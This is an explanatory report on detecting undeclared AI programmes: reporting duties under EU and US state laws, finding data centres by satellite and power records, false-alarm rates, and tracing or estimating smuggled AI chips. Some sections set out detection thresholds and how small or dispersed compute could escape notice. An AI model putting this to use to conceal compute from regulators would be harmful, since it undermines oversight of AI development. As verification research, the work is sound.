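# How governments detect undeclared AI weapons and intelligence programmes, and how far tips can be trusted

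## What an undeclared AI programme is and who looks for it

An undeclared AI programme is AI work that a state or company hides from a body it must inform, or from rivals who want to know about it. It might be software that picks targets for an air force, a police system for tracking dissidents, or a powerful model that a company trains without telling its regulator. Governments look for this work using satellite images, trade records, contracts, spies, inspections and people who volunteer information, as they learned to do when searching for hidden nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Few discoveries of hidden AI work have been publicly confirmed, so much of the evidence about which methods succeed comes from older cases.

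All of these methods produce evidence of uneven quality. A building with a large electricity supply may house a military laboratory or the servers of an online shop. An engineer who reports a secret project may be truthful, mistaken, motivated by money, or working for the other side. A government has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and its interpretation depends first on the kind of secrecy involved.

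### Secrecy, broken duties and broken bans

Most military AI is secret and lawful. States rarely publish how their weapons work, and international law does not generally require them to. The United States Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for years before acknowledging it in 1988, and broke no treaty by keeping it secret.

When a state has a duty to report an activity, failing to report it is a violation even if the activity itself is allowed. Iran imported natural uranium in 1991 without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons. Iran was allowed to own the uranium, but its failure to report the import broke its agreement with the agency.

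Some work is illegal even if a state declares it openly. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans biological weapons outright, but after joining it the Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme to make them. Such bans can cover AI without a separate AI treaty. A state that used a model to develop a biological weapon would breach the convention, as it would if it used any other tool.

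Officials and reporters often confuse these cases, which causes problems. A ministry that learns of a rival's secret targeting software can use that knowledge for its own defence, but it has no violation to report and no body to report it to. If it discovered unreported uranium instead, the matter would go to the IAEA's board.

No treaty in force obliges a state to declare its AI weapons. The closest is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have argued for more than a decade about autonomous weapons, which, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but no protocol deals with them specifically.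 The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for government experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and a single objector can block a measure because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported.

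Even a binding protocol might not require states to declare their weapons, since its supporters want to prohibit some weapons and restrict others, and a treaty could do both without such a requirement. States that have joined the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check that a new weapon is lawful, but they need not publish the result. So for the AI work of states, "undeclared" nearly always means secret from rivals.

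### What companies must report

Companies do have duties to report, and the European Union asks for the earliest notice. Since August 2025 its AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission, whose AI Office handles such models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so notice can be due before training ends. Developers can know beforehand that a model will cross the threshold because they allot computing capacity well in advance, according to the Act's recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If the Commission learns of a model that no company reported, it may itself designate the model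 as one with systemic risk.

Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and count later fine-tuning along with the original training. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework and the annual outside audits, which neither of the other states requires,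 start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | Threshold | What the authority receives before a model's release | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025 | 10²⁵ | Notice of the model within two weeks | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | 15 days |
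| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Names of the company and its main owners; similar risk summaries | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ | A disclosure statement; similar risk summaries | 72 hours |

None of the three state laws requires a company to announce a training run. A company must publish its report on a new model when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. New York's disclosure statement covers the developer, its offices, its owners and its contact people, but not its models. So a company could train a model larger than anything on the market, use it only internally, and comply with all three laws, provided it kept up its general filings and told the truth in its risk summaries. An employee who reported that model to a state regulator might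 be accurate without describing anything illegal. In Europe, the same report could point to a missed notification if the company was bringing the model to the European market.

In California and New York, a company must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident or publish a required document, and up to $3 million for later ones. The additional penalty for not filing the disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, which is negligible for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

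These duties also don't cover governments' own work. The EU Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the state laws leave "lawful activity of the federal government" out of their definition of catastrophic risk.

### Chips, operations and megawatts

A threshold measured in computing operations cannot be observed directly, so searchers have to convert it into things they might find, namely the number of chips and the amount of electricity it implies.

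Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The total across all adjustments is the model's training compute. Specialised chips do this arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip two and a half times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5.

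The number of chips that a training run needs is

N = C ÷ (r × u × t)

where C is the training compute, r the speed of one chip, u the share of that speed that the chips reach in practice, and t the length of the run in seconds. Take 10²⁶ operations, an H100's 10¹⁵ a second, a working share of 35 per cent and a run of 90 days. The answer is about 37,000 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, and with its share of the server, the network and the cooling the figure is roughly 1,400. The whole run then needs some 50 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 American homes use. At the EU's threshold the same sum gives 3,700 chips and 5 megawatts, which is an unremarkable size for a data centre.

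The arithmetic is rough, since a run four times as long needs a quarter of the chips, and newer chips do more work per watt. The measure also fits the legal thresholds poorly, because the laws count all the training a model has ever had, while a building reveals at most its current capacity. Companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions, so a 50-megawatt site is evidence that somebody could train a model above 10²⁶ operations, but only weak evidence that somebody has. It helps searchers that only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ when Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* appeared, though the law firm cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

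Software for targeting, surveillance or hacking has no such minimum size. A team can adapt someone else's trained model on a few chips in an ordinary office, and an investigator would learn nothing from its electricity bill. Sometimes even the finished product reveals little, because a drone steered by a pilot and one that chooses its own target may share the same airframe and differ only in their code. Autonomous capabilities are spreading through armed forces, yet public information does not always show how much a human took part in a given attack, as Anews observes.

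The easiest programme to find is not necessarily the most dangerous. Searches based on power lines and chip shipments will work best against very large training projects and will mostly miss small teams. To find those teams, investigators depend far more on documents and people, and there may be little physical evidence to check a person's report against.

### Who searches, and within what limits

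Intelligence services have the widest legal powers. Britain's foreign service, MI6, works under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows a minister to authorise acts abroad that British law would otherwise punish, though the countries where its officers operate treat those acts as espionage. On 5 December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, told the Doha Forum in Qatar that the service was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI* has a fuller quotation, in which the risks include faster development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* adds that MI6 is interested in how both states and rogue actors abuse the technology. The speech is good evidence that the subject is among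 MI6's priorities. Neither report mentions MI6 finding a hidden programme, and most of the dangers Metreweli listed come from using models, which leaves a much smaller footprint than training them.

Regulators work openly and depend on what the law lets them ask for. New York's new AI office, DIGIT, has opened a registration portal, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California and New York must each set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. Officials in both states must review reports from developers, but under the law they only "may" review reports from the public, so they can lawfully leave an outsider's tip unread. Regulators' powers to demand records or enter buildings differ between laws.

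Export-control officers look for undeclared programmes by tracking goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses sales of advanced chips to certain countries. It can also visit foreign buyers to check that the chips are where the paperwork says they are, but only if the host government agrees. Treaty inspectors also depend on consent, which a state gives in advance when it joins the treaty. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, can enter nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements that let them in. No equivalent treaty exists for AI, so there are no treaty inspectors to look for undeclared AI programmes.

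Journalists and independent researchers cannot force anyone to give them information. Subject to the laws on theft and official secrets, they may read company filings, buy satellite images, interview whoever will talk to them, and publish what they find. Their main advantage is that they publish, so other people can check the work and a government can cite it without exposing its own sources.

Evidence reaches these searchers by different routes, and the route affects how far to trust it. A tip is information that someone offers an authority without being asked. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at the electrical company Siemens, sent the British embassy in Oslo anonymous letters describing German work on radar, rockets and other weapons. Many British officials thought the letters were a German trick, but R. V. Jones, a young scientist working with MI6, judged them genuine,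 and most of their contents proved right over the following years. If Mayer had gone to MI6 in person to offer his secrets, he would have been a walk-in. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing by their own organisation, and the three state laws differ in how far they protect whistleblowers.

An intelligence service chooses which spies to recruit. Soviet intelligence recruited Melita Norwood in the 1930s, and her job as a secretary at a British metals research association later gave Moscow access to papers from the atomic bomb project. Metreweli (2025), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, named "recruiting and running agents" as part of the work that MI6 does far from its headquarters. Technical sensors collect evidence without an informant. In October 1962 an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in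 Cuba, and analysts identified the missiles from the pictures.

An intelligence service can question a spy further or send an aircraft back for more pictures, but Jones could not ask the anonymous letter writer for more information. However, the letter described what German engineers intended to build, which a photograph of a factory roof would not have shown.

Repetition can make any of this material look stronger than it is. On 1 December 2026 a fake transcript of a telephone call between the British and French leaders appeared on a Japanese-language blog. Pro-Russian social media channels picked it up, then television stations and officials in Moscow, and within days Russia's foreign minister cited it on stage at the same Doha Forum, as LBC reported. An analyst who counted each of those appearances as a separate source would have been misled by circular reporting, in which one claim arrives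 by several routes and looks like several independent claims.

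## Finding large computing sites by satellite and power use

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and a data centre must remove that heat or shut down. A site drawing 50 megawatts, roughly what a 90-day training run at the American states' threshold takes, therefore needs a great deal of cooling machinery, which most designs put outdoors. It also needs a high-capacity grid connection and, nearly always, backup generators. Commercial satellites can photograph all of this, so very large sites are the part of an undeclared AI programme that outsiders have the best chance of finding.

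Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the non-profit research group maps the world's large AI data centres, is the fullest public account of how to look for such sites.

### Locating the building

Epoch's researchers usually start with a company announcement, news story, trade database or social media post, which may narrow the search to a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings, and matched them to a known Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. When the images produce nothing, the researchers go back to documents, because a building permit often gives an exact address.

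From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts look for the equipment around it. Cooling units appear as rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators are narrower boxes in a regular row. There should also be a substation nearby, which in the United States is usually a grey slab crowded with transformers and cables. Hospitals have generators and factories have substations, but few ordinary buildings have all three kinds of equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) lists trucks and loading bays around the edge of a building as signs of a warehouse instead. The federation, an American research group that also studies nuclear sites from orbit, warns that designs vary by country. In the Emirates, for example, builders may put substations indoors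 because of the heat.

Analysts can notice a site at several stages of construction, as workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up steel, add a roof and walls, and then install cooling and power equipment. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten metres per pixel, which is enough to spot cleared land and new roofs. Counting cooling fans requires a purchased image at about 30 centimetres per pixel. Images taken before the roof goes on are especially useful because the layout of the foundations can suggest how many rows of computers the hall will hold.

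A finished building may still be empty, so analysts look for movement to tell whether it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when land clearing began after an official ceremony. Epoch judged the first building operational in June 2025 because spinning fans had left coloured smears in the image. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but Epoch did not yet count it as operational because there was no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the roof. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch counted it.

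Cloud can block ordinary satellite images for weeks in some regions. Radar satellites avoid this problem because they supply their own signal. A satellite that repeats its flight path can collect radar images of one site on different dates, which analysts can layer to measure changes, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York.

Thermal images offer a more direct test of whether a site is running. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* argues that heat from chillers and substations shows when a site goes live. The claim is plausible but needs independent testing, because SatVu sells these images and the Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research. Masley, a blogger criticising a paper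 on data centres and land temperature, points out that the satellite measures the uppermost surface, so a data centre can look hotter than the fields around it just because it is a building. It would be better to compare a site with images of it from before it opened, or with a warehouse next door.

### From fans to chips

Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling. Its researchers took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. They then calculate

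IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

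That match is unusually good. Epoch says the true capacity of a unit could be double or half the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but this slightly overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers had tuned it on the same comparisons. They now expect an estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

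Getting from power to chips takes one more division:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the rest of the server and the network, and for many chips Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. The analyst also has to know which chip is inside, which photographs of the roof don't show. Epoch infers it from who owns the site and what that company was buying a few months before the building opened. Figures from Epoch's directory show that it matters a great deal which chip is assumed.

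| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 850 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 810 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1,270 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 2,100 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, because Horinger uses Huawei chips, which do less work per watt. An analyst who photographed an unknown Chinese site and assumed it held the newest American chips would overstate its capacity by about that much if it held Huawei's. Assuming Chinese chips when the site holds smuggled American ones would understate it.

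### How much of the world the map covers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented the first version of the map, which covered 13 American sites. These held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* (2025). That figure is still often quoted but out of date. By September 2026 the map covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the worldwide total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and on 3 December Epoch put the share at 46 per cent. The 96 sites listed shortly before then could draw 19.6 gigawatts in total, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

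Epoch's estimate that it has mapped 46 per cent of the world's capacity has a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch started with the largest sites, mostly in the United States. It says that many sites under 100 megawatts have never made the news and could together hold a lot of computing.

A more serious limit for undeclared programmes is that owners had announced most of these sites or filed public documents about them. The map is good evidence that outsiders can measure a data centre once they know where it is, but much weaker evidence that they could find one whose owner had disclosed nothing. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone are well suited to finding such sites, because the buildings may be too generic to pick out without a lead.

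### Checking announcements against images

The federation's two case studies compare information published by companies or utilities with satellite images. The first covers a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images show the steel only nearing completion around August. The federation thinks Khazna was optimistic or wanted the project to look further along, but allows that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also changed its schedule from opening by the third quarter of 2025 to finishing an initial phase in December 2026.

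Governments looking for undeclared work worry about owners who build more than they admit. The federation's other case is closer to this problem. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI runs a data centre called Colossus, which is separate from Colossus 2. The local utility had published an image marking two substations, one of 8 megawatts and one planned for 150. A later image showed a third substation about as large as the second, so the federation inferred another 150 megawatts. The utility's statements support this estimate. Because it made them before the federation wrote its report, the exercise tested the method but was not a prediction.

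At the same site, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. In April 2025 an aircraft hired for the purpose photographed 35. The federation calls this a clear violation. After public complaints xAI started removing the extra turbines, and in July it obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. An October image shows 12.

Colossus was already known, and analysts could compare the number of turbines in the photograph with the number in the permits. Without the permits, an analyst who counted 35 turbines could have concluded only that the site used a lot of power.

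### Why small sites disappear

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a data centre can get before these methods fail. They wrote the paper for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, to test whether a treaty limiting AI could be enforced. Their answer is that sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if the owner makes no effort to hide them. (They allow about one kilowatt per H100. With the fuller allowance for cooling and networks used earlier, 10,000 chips would need nearer 14 megawatts.)

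How small a site satellite images can reveal depends on its cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a hall for 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. An operator with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. An installation of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing visible from outside identifies it.

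A 90-day training run at the American states' threshold is well within the detectable range, but one at the European threshold needs only about 5 megawatts. A company could therefore train a model that it must report to the Commission in a building that satellites would probably not single out.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It rests on a program that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not say how many larger sites the program found. If it found ten out of ten, its true miss rate could still be about one in four, whereas a hundred out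 of a hundred would rule out a rate much above 3 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of this in their limitations section. They note that the figure comes from a single open study, that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that deliberate concealment is poorly understood. When they allow for concealment, they no longer rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

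### Electricity records and other sensors

Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most offices and shops use far less at night. A utility could search its customers' records for large, steady loads, but it would find smelters, paper mills, chip factories, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines as well as data centres. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 crypto-mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. A search that included loads of around one megawatt would also find cold stores, telephone exchanges and large supermarkets.

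The method also depends on the utility's cooperation, so it is far more useful to a regulator checking domestic companies than to an intelligence service watching a rival state. A site that generates its own electricity, as xAI's did in part with turbines, will show up poorly in the grid's records or not at all.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect less from other sensors. The heavy data traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building, so someone monitoring the external connection would see little. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from fans and compressors might help with underground sites, but they must be placed nearby, so someone must already suspect the site.

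### What false alarms do to a search

Even a good test produces many wrong answers when it is applied to many sites. If analysts had a test that could tell an undeclared AI site from an ordinary data centre, and it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the ordinary ones, it would raise about 10 false alarms for every 1,000 ordinary data centres checked. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has shown that such a test exists.

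Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who study computing infrastructure, estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The table assumes that each group contains exactly one undeclared site and that the test always detects it.

| Group searched | Ordinary sites | False alarms at 1% | Chance that a flagged site is the real one |
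|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | 3 to 13 | 1 in 4 to 1 in 14 |
| Data centres above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | 100 to 300 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 300 |

Analysts could study a dozen large sites closely, buying new satellite images and reading the permits for each. Checking three hundred would be harder, especially if it required visits to sites in countries that refuse them. A search for sites using less than 0.1 megawatts would have to include ordinary commercial buildings, and a 1% false-alarm rate across a million of those would produce 10,000 false alarms.

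The table assumes that there is an undeclared site to find, so it overstates the chance that a flag is right if there might not be one. If the analysts think there is only one chance in ten that the large group contains any undeclared site, the chance that a given flag is right drops to between 1 and 3 per cent. Even a vague lead from a person or a document is therefore valuable. A report that names a province reduces the number of ordinary sites in the search, and so the number of false alarms.

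A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Two independent tests, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce about three false alarms among 30,000 ordinary sites. Satellite images and power records measure different things, but in practice their mistakes will overlap. For example, a large refrigerated warehouse has rows of fans on the roof and a flat electricity load at night, so it could cause a false alarm in both. Koopmanschap and Barten count the two tests as independent.

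### An image shows a building and not its purpose

Analysts who are sure they have found an AI data centre still do not know what it is for. The cooling would look the same whether the chips were training a model or sorting targets for an air force. Epoch AI is often unsure even who uses the sites on its map, because AI companies rent capacity under private contracts. Epoch's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as the site's user and marks the entry "speculative".

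Cooling gives some indication of the type of computing, because racks of AI chips run much hotter than ordinary servers. At Horinger, two of the three building zones have cooling on the scale that AI work requires and the third does not. But crypto mines also run hot, and some buildings that can house AI chips have no obvious fans when seen from above. One of Amazon's standard data centres, for example, can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips without showing any.

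Undeclared work inside a declared building is the hardest kind to detect by satellite. A company could run an unreported training job at a known site, or an army could rent part of a commercial data centre, without changing anything on the roof. Satellite images can be strong evidence that a facility exists, how big it is and when it opened, and they can contradict an owner who lies about any of these. They should do very little to change a government's view of what happens inside.

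### How much computing power could stay hidden

Since small sites can escape notice, some researchers instead estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten start with figures from Epoch, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Much of the remainder belongs to known smaller companies or to buyers in China, and they expect that further work would leave about a million chips missing from the records. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

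It is a very loose ceiling. A million chips at a kilowatt each would draw a gigawatt, about as much as the largest data centre on Epoch's map, which nobody is likely to overlook. If a large hidden stock exists, it is probably spread across many sites, each too small for satellites to pick up. Spreading the chips out makes them harder to use for a single training run, although methods for training across distant sites are improving.

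*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, imagines that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and track every chip. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could set aside between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side competently. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expresses the same result as the share of existing chips the two governments could track down, 98.5 per cent, but adds no independent support because it draws on the same supplement.

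The method assumes cooperation that does not exist today. Chipmakers would have to sell only to licensed customers, auditors from both countries would have to check that they did, and investigators would need access to the sales records. Finding most chips by satellite is the easy part, because they are in sites too big to hide.

In the scenario the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range, though small as a percentage, comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Even the low end is about five times what a 90-day training run at the American states' threshold needs, if the chips could work together. The AI Futures Project replies that what matters is how a covert project would fare in the race with everyone else. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading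 laboratories had before the deal, and the group gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win.

Critics have challenged the premises more than the arithmetic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change that the policy requires. He notes that the scenario itself gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years if it did. A reader of the group's blog argued that China might gain from the agreement even if its covert project failed, because the United States would have slowed down in the meantime, so a low chance of success would not necessarily deter it from cheating. That seems right to the extent that China's leaders care more about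 relative position than about the dangers of AI. This objection weakens the claim that cheating would be pointless, but it does not change the estimate of how much could be hidden.

The estimates also leave out what governments know privately. In August 2019 President Donald Trump posted a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad that independent analysts judged far sharper than any satellite image on sale. Intelligence services can combine such pictures with intercepted messages and reports from spies, but it is unclear from outside whether they have done so for AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the United States secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power. Better cameras would probably lower the detection limit to somewhat below 10 megawatts, but they would not help find a hundred chips in a container, which looks ordinary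 at any resolution.

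## Tracing AI chips, sellers and payments

Making, selling, shipping and paying for AI chips all leave records, often held by companies that know nothing about a secret programme. A satellite cannot pick out a hundred chips in a container, but investigators may be able to establish from these records that chips are missing, roughly how many, and who had them last, even if they cannot find the building where the chips are kept.

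Chips are easier to follow than buildings because few companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced logic chips, the parts that do the arithmetic, and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory for such chips to remain too large and complex to build for some years. A hidden programme therefore depends on the same few suppliers as everyone else.

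AI chips become harder to trace after they leave the factory. Nvidia, whose designs account for most of the world's AI computing capacity, sells many of its chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers. The servers may then pass through distributors before they reach a user. Customs officers see what the exporter declares at each border, but nobody has to tell Nvidia when a server is later resold.

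### Subtracting the known owners

The basic method is bookkeeping:

unaccounted for = chips sold − chips with a known owner

Subtracting 15.7 million from 20.2 million, both Epoch's figures, leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch assigned 1.12 million of these to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists small cloud companies, government-sponsored projects and national laboratories among the others. Most of these other owners have nothing to hide, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten's ceiling is only about a million.

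Even when chips have a "known owner", the number assigned to that owner may be an estimate. Nvidia tells investors that about half its data-centre revenue comes from four or five very large customers. Financial analysts estimate how that half divides between Microsoft, Amazon and the others, and Epoch AI checks those estimates against each company's spending on equipment. Epoch could be more exact about CoreWeave, a cloud company that published its chip count and power capacity when it sold shares to the public. It estimated that CoreWeave held about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A private company in Malaysia does not publish such figures, so its holdings are harder to estimate.

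The figure of 15.7 million is therefore an estimate. An error of 5 per cent would be about 785,000, more than three-quarters of the million that supposedly remains. A government that could read the order books of Nvidia and the server makers would get a far more accurate figure, because it would not have to infer chip numbers from revenue.

Sales figures are also an imprecise measure of how many chips are in use, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server maker, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Chinese companies may rent American chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally permit, and Epoch counts those chips as the cloud company's.

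The biggest weakness of sales records is that the buyer may no longer have the chips. A seller's accounts look the same whether a small cloud company runs its servers itself or passes them on to someone else. Epoch reasonably assumes that Nvidia's biggest customers did not divert their chips, but the same can't be assumed of many smaller buyers. Researchers need evidence of smuggling to find out how many chips have been diverted.

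### How many chips were smuggled

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips reached China anyway by 2025. It uses two approaches, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China and the other on chips for sale inside it.

Epoch collected public allegations of chip diversion from indictments and news investigations. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. The evidence varies widely between cases. In the case of the company Hao Global, a plea deal supports the claim that the chips reached China, but it concerned only 1,776 of them.

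Epoch discounts the allegations for error and then scales them up for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = (alleged chips × share of allegations that hold up) ÷ detection rate

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and between none and all of the chips missing from Megaspeed. Using the midpoints gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which lowers the figure to roughly 153,000. The final estimate then depends on what fraction of all smuggling has been discovered.

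| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's simulation of this route varies every input at once and gives a median of 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces nearly all of that spread, so better evidence about any single case would narrow it only a little.

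Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch's median estimate of 25 per cent relies on studies of tax evasion, where the authorities catch about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they catch about a third. Its 90 per cent range is 10 to 80 per cent, although a note in the same study gives 10 to 60. Epoch argues that chip smugglers are easier to detect than most offenders, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is plausible for dealers with many customers, but a state agency buying for one secret project would have fewer customers and more reason to be careful. An average drawn from tax evaders could therefore badly overstate the chance of catching it.

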